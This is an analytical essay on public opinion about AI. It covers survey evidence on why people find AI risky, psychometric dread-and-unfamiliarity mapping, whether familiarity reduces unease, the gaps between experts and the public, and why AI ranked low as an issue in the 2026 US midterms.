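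This is a real association, but it leaves nearly four-fifths of the differences in trust unexplained, and it can't show what causes what. People who already trust AI may reach for friendlier comparisons. Each participant also wrote a metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which could have nudged the two into line. (Experiments that vary how human-like the language is are a better way to test for an effect.)

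The study assumed that people have difficulty finding words for AI but didn't test this, since no group was asked to describe AI without a metaphor. It does show that thousands of people could produce a comparison when paid to, and some of them described their uncertainty about AI precisely. One person likened AI to a tame wolf, which is "really cool" and potentially dangerous. Another chose a dog that is gentle and loving but might suddenly bite. About 4% named a genie or a similar magical being, and one of them explained that a genie can create both good and bad things.

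### Reasons for rating AI's risks high

A better test is to ask worried people what worries them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) did this in a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In that survey, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. A random half of the sample then had the chance to type the main reason for a high rating, and Pew's staff sorted the answers into categories. An answer could fall into more than one. Pew Research Center (2025) lists the results for the 1,515 people who got the question:

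| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Makes information less accurate or harder to trust | 18% |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 17% |
| People will use it for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% |
| Unclear answer | 4% |
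| No answer | 16% |

About 80% gave a reason that Pew could interpret. Fewer than 1% wrote that they didn't know, and another 1% expressed only a general dislike of AI. The most common worry, cited by 22%, was that AI will make people dependent, lazy or less able to think. A teacher wrote that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving skills by struggling with real learning. A man in his forties wrote that criminals could fake someone's voice and frame them for things they never said.

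Americans seem to find it no harder to say why AI is dangerous than to say why it is useful. When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason, 16% wrote nothing. When it asked the same of people who rated AI's benefits as high, 20% left the answer blank, as did 22% of those who rated the benefits as low. Unclear answers were about equally common in all three groups, at between 4% and 6%. Most of the blanks therefore probably come from people who don't feel like typing, rather than from people who can't put their fear into words.

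This evidence is limited because Pew chose which answers to print, probably favouring fluent ones, and because putting an answer in a category can make it look more definite than it was. For example, "AI taking over", which accounts for 9% of the answers, could include both a careful argument about loss of control and an answer that consisted only of the words "AI taking over".

Still, among the studies that let people explain their views at length, this is the only one with a probability sample. Its respondents hadn't signed up to write about AI, so it is the best guide to what an ordinary worried person would say.

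### What people say when they have more room

Studies that ask people to write more get more detailed answers. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 330 Americans through Prolific and built a website where participants recorded their views. As a warm-up, participants described AI as they would to a friend.

The researchers sorted these descriptions into four clusters. In the largest, 132 people described AI as a system that finds patterns and makes predictions. Another 81 described it as a human-like companion, 76 as a disruptive force that changes jobs and social norms, and 41 as an assistant that saves time.

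Participants then wrote their fears and hopes, before the website showed them what prominent people in AI think. Removing duplicates left 86 fears and 75 hopes. The most common theme by far was fewer jobs, with 144 mentions. One participant reasoned that companies would prefer AI because it needs no health insurance or time off. A healthcare worker worried about being liable for a machine's wrong diagnosis. Criminal and commercial misuse came up 66 times and misinformation 55 times, including AI that imitates the voices of loved ones. Moreira and colleagues summarize the public's fear as AI getting out of control, but none of the five main themes in these written answers is about that.

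The website required answers of 70 to 350 characters, so participants couldn't just write "scary". They also earned about $12 an hour and had to pass attention checks. The study therefore shows that a varied group of Americans can write down a detailed fear when required to, but it can't show how many already had one in mind.

British adults gave similar answers in conversation. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,263 members of its panel what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. The interviewer then asked up to 12 follow-up questions, adapted to each reply. The participants had chosen to take part and don't represent the population. Software sorted the conversations into 14 themes. Productivity came up in 53% of the conversations, misuse and online harms in 32%, employment in 31%, and regulation and corporate power in 27%.

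Safety and catastrophic risk came up in 26%, and the people who raised it returned to it about six times on average. A man in Scotland compared AI to water, which he enjoys drinking but wouldn't want as a tsunami heading for his house. Another man described criminals copying a child's voice to frighten a parent with a false emergency, and a participant in the American study worried about much the same scam.

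The 26% includes concerns about military use and other large-scale harm, so it isn't the share who fear extinction. Follow-up questions probably drew out worries that people would not have typed into a text box, and people who dislike AI too much to chat with it did not take part. Even so, the interviews suggest that people who first answer vaguely often have something more specific in mind.

### Which explanation fits the answers

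People's answers about AI are vague mainly when the question allows only a short answer. Most people gave a reason when Pew Research Center asked for one, so a shortage of words explains very little of the vagueness.

Lack of knowledge is a better explanation, particularly for people who can't rate the risks at all. In Pew's survey, 17% of adults with no more than a high school education were unsure how large AI's risks are, compared with 5% of those with a postgraduate degree. In Britain, DSIT found that 84% of people aged 16 to 19 said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over. When asked how AI might benefit society, the oldest group most often answered "don't know".

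Among people who worry about AI, however, knowledge seems to affect how they describe their concerns more than what those concerns are. Moreira and colleagues found that participants who knew less about AI gave simpler and more personal examples, while those who knew more tended to weigh wider benefits against drawbacks. But both groups mentioned job losses 22 times and bias in AI systems 18 times. The British trend also weakens the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it, since "scary" became more common while more people said they could explain AI.

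The evidence best fits a public with mixed feelings about AI. Pew asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits in separate questions, and 15% rated both as high. If the two ratings were unrelated, the expected share would be 57% of 25%, or about 14%. So people who see great benefits in AI are about as likely as anyone else to see great risks. If the public were split between one camp that loves AI and another that fears it, we would expect fewer people to rate both as high.

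This is also stronger evidence of mixed feelings than the share who choose the middle option in Pew's question on concern and excitement.

Other surveys found similar results. In DSIT's 2024 survey, where "scary" was the top word, 43% expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 33% a negative one. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 American citizens choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" was the most common choice at 54%, while 47% chose "concerned". Slingshot Strategies similarly concluded from its recorded answers that Americans use AI and see its potential, but that concern is widespread.

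It would be a mistake to treat this ambivalence as ignorance that a good explanation could cure. Someone could learn exactly how companies train language models and still not know whether their job will exist in ten years. Experts don't know either. "Unsure" may be the most accurate of the popular one-word answers. (Risk psychologists would add that dread and unfamiliarity are separate reactions, so "scary" and "unsure" needn't have the same source.)

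People are much less specific about extinction than about scams or schoolwork. Among the 57% of adults in Pew's survey who rated the risks as high, 17% gave loss of human control as their main reason and 9% mentioned AI taking over, which is about 10% and 5% of all adults. Pew asked only for the main reason, so more people may worry about losing control as a secondary matter. But the shares are far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI's threat to human survival. Many of those people would probably mention lazy students or faked voices if a pollster asked what worried them most.

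## Dread, unfamiliarity and whether experience reduces unease

A technology can frighten people because it could do terrible damage, or unsettle them because it is poorly understood. Risk psychologists have distinguished these reactions since the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards such as nuclear power and lawnmowers. If their findings apply to AI, some of the public's unease comes from AI being new and should fade as people get used to it.

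### How psychologists map hazards

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from economic data how much risk a society accepts in return for a benefit. He assumed that people had arrived at roughly the right balance through trial and error. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people directly instead. In *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high, and the risk they saw in an activity had little systematic relationship to the benefit they saw in it. These results count against Starr's assumption, at least as a description of what people think.

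Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm because it uses rating scales to measure perceived risk. The participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including how new it was, how well scientists understood it, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

Nine scales are more than anyone needs, because some of them rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a way of finding the few dimensions behind them. The researchers average everyone's ratings, which gives a table with one row for each hazard and one column for each scale. They calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates, and then look for a small number of underlying scores that would reproduce those correlations. With two such scores, the model is:

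average rating of a hazard on a scale ≈ a × (the hazard's dread) + b × (the hazard's unfamiliarity)

Each scale has its own a and b. On a scale for catastrophic potential, a is large and b is close to zero, so the rating depends almost entirely on dread. On a scale for newness, a is close to zero and b is large.

Paul Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) mapped 81 hazards on two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk when people judge it catastrophic, uncontrollable and fatal, and high on unknown risk when they judge it new, unobservable and poorly understood. Slovic reported that dread mattered most for what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk.

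### Where AI might fall on the map

| Hazard | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mower | Low | Low | Measured |
| Nuclear reactor accident | Very high | Fairly high | Measured |
| AI | Probably high | Probably high | Inferred |

A power mower can take off a toe, but its owner chooses to use it, can see the danger and can switch it off. A mower accident can't kill a whole town. People have little choice about living near a reactor, can't see radiation, and may not fall ill from exposure until years later.

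AI seems closer to the reactor. Many people tell pollsters that it could threaten human survival, and some name loss of control as their main worry. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people chose to use the internet and smartphones but often don't know when they are dealing with AI. A hazard that people can't see or refuse would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

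The placement is still a guess, because it draws on answers to other questions rather than ratings of AI alongside other hazards on the original scales. Giving AI a single point may also be a mistake. A chatbot that suggests recipes probably belongs near the mower, and an AI system that escapes human control may belong beyond the reactor. A respondent who rates "AI" has to choose one of these or blend them, and the researcher can't tell which.

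### Germans rate 71 statements about AI

One way around this problem is to ask about many uses of AI separately. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They recruited 1,100 German adults from an online panel, matched to the population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person rated 15 random statements, so each statement was rated by about 230 people. Participants judged how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

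| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −31 | −50 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| independently drives cars | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
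| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

Participants saw some risk in nearly every AI development, including ones they welcomed, such as AI diagnosing illness. The exceptions were harmless developments, such as AI being humorous.

Brauner and colleagues then asked how far the risk and benefit of a statement predict its overall value. Leaving out a small term that was not statistically significant, their result is:

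value ≈ 1 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit

For AI that supervises private life, the formula gives 1 − (0.49 × 67) − (0.67 × 28), or about −51, which matches the rating. Benefit has a larger weight than risk, so a development that people find useful, such as self-driving cars, can get a positive rating even if they think it fairly risky.

Risk and benefit together account for about 96% of the differences in value between statements, but a close fit between "useful" and "positive" was almost guaranteed because the two words mean nearly the same thing to most people.

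The ratings also look more like quick reactions than careful judgements. Participants rated AI destroying humanity as a lower personal risk than AI making political decisions. They also rated it as less useless than AI creating valuable art for sale, which scored −38 for benefit. Perhaps they didn't take the end of humanity seriously enough to rate it properly. Across the 71 statements, there was no significant relationship between likelihood and risk, so participants don't seem to have marked down the risk of outcomes they considered unlikely. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures gut reactions rather than considered assessments.

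These studies belong to the psychometric tradition, but they measure risk, benefit and value rather than dread or newness, so they can't show whether the table above places AI correctly.

### Why averages may not describe anyone

The map of hazards is based on averages across people, and a pattern in averages may not hold for any one person. For example, Anna and Ben might rate, from 1 to 7, how much they dread a reactor and a mower and how strictly they want each regulated. Anna dreads the reactor (7) and not the mower (1), but wants moderate regulation of both (4). Ben dreads both moderately (4), but wants strict regulation of the reactor (7) and hardly any of the mower (1).

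The reactor averages 5.5 for both dread and regulation, and the mower averages 2.5 for both. These averages make dread and the demand for regulation seem perfectly correlated, even though Anna's dread has no effect on the rules she wants and Ben wants strict rules for some other reason. Slovic's finding about hazards therefore doesn't establish that a person who dreads AI more will want more regulation of it. Researchers have to compare people to test that.

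The German data allow a partial check, because Brauner and colleagues analysed them both by statement and by person. Statements that seemed riskier also seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit in it (−0.64). The two analyses differed on likelihood. People who expected more of the developments to happen saw somewhat more risk in AI, but statements seen as more likely were not seen as significantly riskier.

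Even the analysis by person compares optimists with pessimists. It doesn't examine why one participant's opinion varies from statement to statement, which would be the closest test of how a person thinks.

The negative correlation across people also seems to conflict with Pew's finding that Americans who see great benefits in AI are about as likely as others to see great risks. Differences in the questions may explain this. Pew asked about AI as a whole, so a person could easily think of new medicines when rating benefits and scams when rating risks. The Germans rated one development at a time, and it is harder to see the same development as both useful and dangerous to oneself.

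### Judging a threat and feeling afraid

People can rate something as very risky without fearing it. Most people would rate a tiger as very dangerous, but few visitors are frightened of one in a zoo. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) presents a questionnaire that distinguishes perceived risk from fear. It draws on a theory that people feel fear after judging that a threat is large and that they have little ability to cope with it.

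In autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT, 891 members of a German volunteer panel answered questions about AI used in one of three settings: bank loans, job applications or medical treatment. They rated how threatening it would be if AI recognized something, predicted something, recommended an action or made the decision itself. They then rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt.

People found AI that makes decisions the most threatening in every setting. In medicine, the average threat rating on a five-point scale was 1.8 for AI that detects diseases and 4.0 for AI that decides on the treatment. This fits the idea that loss of control is a large part of what people dread about AI. It also suggests that "fear of AI" is too broad a phrase, since the same people may be happy for a computer to read an X-ray.

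Kieslich and colleagues found that people who saw more threat also felt more fear, but they describe the effect as small. Rating one function, such as prediction, one point more threatening went with about 0.19 points more fear. By the same model, someone who rated all four functions one point more threatening would report about three-quarters of a point more fear (4 × 0.19). Perceived threat and fear are therefore related, but a poll on one is a poor substitute for a poll on the other.

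The sample was unusually well educated, with 82% holding the highest German school certificate. This would matter more for a claim about how afraid Germans are than it does for the difference between threat and fear.

### Whether unease fades as AI becomes familiar

Wiblin asked Yam about an argument he could imagine the AI industry making, that people are always nervous about new technology and come to accept whatever has been around since they were children. If this novelty hypothesis is right, unease will fall as people become familiar with AI.

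Yam answered that Americans hadn't reacted to the internet this way. In a 1999 Pew poll, when about 40% of adults were online, 62% said they liked having access to so much information. Some worried about privacy, and others complained about slow connections. She called the comparison "apples and oranges", and asking people whether they liked access to information was unlikely to reveal dread. Still, newness alone evidently doesn't make people uneasy.

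The map of hazards suggests a narrower hypothesis, that experience should reduce unease that comes from unfamiliarity but need not affect dread. By 1987 the public had lived with nuclear reactors for three decades, and reactor accidents were still near the top of Slovic's scale for dread. Those decades had included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and people can learn from experience that a technology is dangerous as well as that it is safe.

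Americans' concern about AI hardly changed while they gained a great deal of experience with it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. Pew changed the question's wording between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the share using ChatGPT also rose every year from 2023.

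That stability hides large movements by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the percentage in each group who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |

The rise in concern among the youngest adults is hard to reconcile with the idea that unease comes from novelty, because younger people use chatbots the most. In February 2026, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. The share of adults under 30 who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11% over the five years.

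Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise among people under 30 since 2023. Even if Pew had interviewed only 200 of them each time, the margin of error on the change would be just under 10 points.

The group's membership also changed as some people turned 18 and others turned 30, but only about a quarter of a twelve-year age band changes in three years. To raise the average by 13 points on their own, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced. Many young adults must therefore have become more concerned themselves as chatbots became ordinary.

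The fall among people aged 50 to 64 supports the hypothesis better. People who aged into this group from the less worried one below it would account for only about 2 of the 12 points. Perhaps people in this group tried chatbots and found them less alarming than they expected. But they are also nearer retirement, so they may have less to lose than a 22-year-old looking for a first office job. Pew's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

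### What a national trend can't show about individuals

The flat American trend doesn't show that using AI fails to reduce unease, because the polls could easily miss even a substantial effect. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 points. If using a chatbot made someone 10 points less likely to be more concerned than excited, and nothing else changed, the new users would lower the national figure by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10). The margin of error on a change between two Pew surveys is about 2.5 points.

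Over the same period, AI systems became much more capable and more people heard about lost jobs. Either change could have raised concern among both users and non-users. The trend could be flat because using AI reduced concern while these changes increased it, or because neither had any effect.

Comparing users with non-users at one moment is more direct, but people decide for themselves whether to use AI. In Britain, DSIT found that 59% of adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, in the previous three months. Among those who hadn't and who answered online, 44% said they preferred to do things without it. A third worried about privacy or security, and 31% worried that it might be inaccurate. If worried people stay away, users will be calmer than non-users even if using AI has no effect on anyone. (Another 32% said they didn't know enough about AI to use it, and these are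 the people whom the novelty hypothesis fits best.)

Across DSIT's age groups, concern doesn't neatly follow use of generative AI either. At least three-quarters of adults under 45 had used it, compared with 8% of those aged 85 and over. Yet 77% of people aged 16 to 19 and 75% of those aged 85 and over were very or somewhat concerned about harmful AI-generated content, both below the national figure of 88%. Teenagers were less likely than any other group to be very concerned. If familiarity were the main influence on concern, the oldest people should have been the most worried.

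In the German study, Brauner and colleagues measured how capable people feel of understanding and using AI, which is closer to experience than age is. People who felt more capable saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). Both correlations are weak, and the first accounts for only about 3% of the differences in perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues also mention a review of earlier studies by Krieger and colleagues, in which familiarity went with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks.

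Perhaps experience does more to show people that AI is useful than to convince them that it is safe. In a Pew Research Center survey, about 30% of American adults (roughly three-fifths of chatbot users) said that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it. In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still worry about AI's effect on jobs.

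A proper test would follow the same people from before they start using AI until some time afterwards, or give access to a random half of a group of non-users. Surveys like these can't replace such a test, but they are evidence against the strong version of the novelty hypothesis, in which familiarity is enough to reduce concern whatever else happens.

### Comparing countries

Familiarity with technology doesn't fully explain how worried people are about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%. Both are rich countries where nearly everyone is online.

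The South Korean result has a precedent. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly expressed worry about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria mostly expressed excitement. South Koreans stood out for emphasizing AI's usefulness.

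Brauner and colleagues also gave their 71 statements to small groups of people in Germany and China. The Chinese participants saw less risk in AI (an average of 4, against 18 for the Germans) and more benefit (22 against 7). They rated the developments in the statements as good overall (20), while the Germans rated them as bad (−12). Familiarity with technology doesn't explain the difference, because the German participants felt more at ease with new technology than the Chinese participants did.

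Risk and benefit had nearly equal weight in the Chinese participants' overall judgment (−0.46 and 0.48), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the German participants (0.72 and −0.34). So the Chinese participants were more positive because they saw more benefit and less risk, not because they gave risk less weight.

These results come from 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people, mostly in their twenties, whom the researchers recruited through friends and colleagues. Only about a dozen people in each country rated any one statement. The average risk rating in the larger German sample was 35, 16 points higher than in this small one, so the two German samples differed slightly more from each other than the small German sample did from the Chinese one. Chinese people may well be more positive about AI, but the size of the measured gap is close to meaningless.

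It isn't clear that national culture explains such gaps. A recent survey of 20 countries by Wang, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that age, sex and education explained more about people's views of AI than cultural measures did.

### Why experts see less risk

AI researchers, the people most familiar with AI, are less worried about it than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, to rate the 71 statements, and compared their answers with those of the 1,100 members of the public. The researchers' average rating for risk was 19, compared with the public's 35, and their average for benefit was 15, compared with −5. Their overall verdict on the developments was still slightly negative, at −4, compared with the public's −20.

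The experts saw more risk than the public in AI that knows everything about them (74 against 61) and in AI that divides society (58 against 47). But they were much calmer about self-driving cars (−11 against 36), and they thought it far less likely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76 against −20). Brauner and colleagues suggest that the wider spread of the experts' ratings reflects more nuanced views. Some of the spread is probably chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, and averages from small samples vary more.

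A common explanation for such gaps is that the public lacks knowledge. Slovic described a similar gap over nuclear power, which members of the League of Women Voters ranked as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and experts ranked 20th. If the experts were right and the public was misinformed, better information might also close the gap over AI. The German finding that people who feel capable with AI see less risk in it fits this explanation.

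However, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that public ignorance is a flawed explanation for unease about AI. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world who had published AI papers, and compared them with the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when asked to pick likely harms from a list, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

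The public and the researchers disagreed mainly about benefits. Over a third of the British public said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. In an American comparison by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public. A campaign to correct exaggerated fears would leave much of this gap in place, because researchers have many of the same fears.

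Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people calmer. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Experts also have gaps in their knowledge. According to Yam, nearly 80% of AI experts in a Pew survey thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of Americans said they did.

The other main explanation is that the public weighs different values than experts do. Slovic argued that when ordinary people call nuclear power risky, they consider expected deaths but also whether it could kill thousands at once, whether it threatens future generations, and whether they consented to it. Someone who knows all the accident statistics can still object to a risk for these reasons. AI experts may have entered the field because they already valued what AI could do, and many make a living from it.

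The German data give this explanation only limited support. The public and the experts reach different overall verdicts mainly because they see different amounts of risk and benefit. Perceived risk does have almost twice as much influence on the public's verdict as on the experts' (a weight of −0.36 against −0.20), but this difference explains little of the gap between the average verdicts. Applying the experts' formula to the public's ratings of risk and benefit gives −20, the same as the public's own verdict. Applying the public's formula to the experts' ratings gives 0, close to their actual −4. The experts' formula gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower baseline, and the two differences roughly cancel.

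That still doesn't show that the public is mistaken. Experts should have some advantage in predicting whether AI will drive cars within ten years, although Brauner and colleagues point out that experts' forecasts are usually only slightly better than other people's. But whether a machine that writes news stories is "useful" depends partly on what one wants from the news, so an expert and a nurse could agree on every prediction about AI and still disagree about its usefulness.

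## Why high concern coexists with low priority

In The Argument's poll of registered voters in mid-2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters held this belief but did not put AI in their top two. This measure does not distinguish a voter who ranks AI third out of twenty issues from one who never thinks about it, so the results can't establish the claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care".

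Salience is a ranking, so it depends on what else is going on, while concern about an issue need not. Someone can be very concerned about ten issues at once, but they can't all rank near the top. AI can therefore become less salient because another issue got worse, even if people are as concerned about AI as before.

Salience also moves much faster than concern usually does. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share naming immigration fell from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May, while the share naming the cost of living rose from 8% to 15%. War with Iran and rising fuel prices probably pushed immigration down people's lists, since it's unlikely that more than half of the people worried about it stopped worrying in three months.

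### Where AI ranked before the midterms

In October 2026, pollsters asked American voters which issues mattered to them before the congressional elections on 3 November. The highest figure for AI came from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,119 adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war.

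Gallup asked registered voters that month how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. The economy, health care and the Iran war led the list, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). 30% rated the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, as extremely important, compared with 47% for the Iran war.

The economy was also first on Pew's October list. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called it "very important" to their vote. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that only 50% of voters called it "extremely important". Voters' views of the economy probably didn't change that much within one month, so a rating means little without the wording of its scale.

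Polls that asked for a single top issue left much less room for AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before the election, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living would decide their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% said immigration (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). That left 13% for all other answers combined. A separate Associated Press survey of voters found a similar order, with about four in ten naming the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten naming the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

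In early October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) also asked 1,381 registered voters to name their most important issue in their own words. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026), based on polling from that month, reports that inflation had been the top issue for four years and had never been more important to Americans in that time.

### Why rating issues gives AI a higher figure than naming one

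In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of voters called limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue. But at most 13% named it as the issue that would decide their vote, because the other 87% named something else. So at least 29% of the same voters (42 minus 13) considered it very important but put another issue first.

People who rate issues one at a time can rate AI highly without rating the economy any lower. The five AP-NORC figures add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. When people can name only one issue, the shares add up to at most 100%, and an issue that everyone ranks fourth gets 0%.

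The war with Iran is a useful comparison because Americans clearly took it seriously. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts to choose the top priority for Congress from a list. The table compares these results with AP-NORC's ratings and Gallup's question from May.

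| Poll | What people did | AI | Iran or foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | Said whether each issue was among the most important | 35% | 64% |
| Pew Research Center | Named one issue in their own words | 2% | 4% |
| Navigator Research | Chose one issue from a list | 1% | 2% |
| Gallup | Named the most important problem in their own words | Under 1% | 5% |

(Pew's category is "Tech/AI". Gallup has no separate category for AI, so its figure is for the advancement of computers and technology.)

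Both issues lose more than nine-tenths of their support when people have to name only one. AI's low salience is therefore partly a result of the question format, which would affect any issue that few people put first. AI got 2% in Pew's poll, the same as crime and slightly more than education and the environment. That share is ordinary for a political issue, although it is strange for something that a quarter of voters think will probably kill everyone.

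Pew also asked a random half of its sample the same question with a list of five issues and a space for any other. The list raised the share naming health care from 4% to 19% and the economy from 27% to 47%, and it cut the share who gave no answer from 27% to 2%. AI wasn't on the list, and hardly anyone can have written it in, since only 3% gave an answer that Pew classified as "something else". Perhaps AI would have risen as health care did if Pew had listed it. Navigator did list AI, though among many more issues, and 1% chose it.

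### The harm feels distant from daily life

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a live discussion of The Argument's poll that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see effects in their own lives. Their argument implies that people expect AI to affect others more than themselves, and that they care most about the parts of AI they can see.

The first prediction holds. More than twice as many Americans told Pew that AI would have a major impact on workers in general as said it would have one on them personally. The second prediction has some support. Voters polled by The Argument opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two industries already most exposed to AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

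But AI's physical presence in data centres doesn't seem to raise its priority by much. Data centres got 30% in Gallup's ratings, about 64% of Iran's figure, while AI in general got 35% in AP-NORC's, about 55% of Iran's. The two polls used different scales, so a gap as small as that between 64% and 55% could easily be due to wording.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that around three in ten voters put the state of democracy first, though few of them can have encountered its decline in ordinary life. Voters evidently can give priority to an abstract issue, at least when the parties fight about it every day.

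Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the country, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. The comparison is a good reason not to treat AI's 6% as permanent. It works less well for extinction, because a court ruling takes effect on a known date and voters can punish those responsible afterward, whereas extinction would leave no voters. They would have to react to some smaller disaster first, and Yank-Jacobs worried that a crisis would be necessary.

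### People see nothing they can do

A voter might be convinced that AI will end humanity, but also that no election will change that. Such a person would not consider AI when deciding how to vote.

If this explanation were right, AI would rank low in questions about votes and much higher in questions that don't ask anyone to act. Gallup's question is of the second kind, since it asks only for the most important problem facing the country. People name problems that Congress could hardly fix, such as moral and family decline (5% in May) and the difficulty of unifying the country (another 5%). A fatalist about AI could name AI just as easily, yet the category for computers and technology never rose above 1% between November 2025 and May 2026.

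Most Americans don't seem to be fatalists about AI policy, either. More than half told Pew in 2024 that they worried about too little regulation, which suggests they think regulation could help. They may still doubt that their own vote will lead to it. To settle the question, a pollster would have to ask people who think extinction is likely whether the government could reduce the risk, and then check whether those who say yes rank AI as a higher priority. On present evidence, a sense of powerlessness probably explains little of the gap between concern and priority.

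### AI enters politics through other issues

Someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of a new data centre may tell a pollster that the top issue is the cost of living. Someone who expects to lose an office job to a chatbot may say "jobs". If many people answer this way, AI should rank low as a named issue while issues connected with it rank high.

Data centres fit the prediction. In exit polls, they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). People also connect data centres with their energy bills. In a January Pew poll cited by The Daily Signal, 38% of Americans thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought mostly good.

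Counting every answer about jobs as concern about AI would hardly change AI's total, because only 1% of Gallup's respondents named unemployment or jobs in May, and only 1% of Pew's wanted to hear about jobs in July. More people named the cost of living, but Lange notes that fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February, and data centres don't affect petrol prices. Most of the anger about prices would probably exist without AI.

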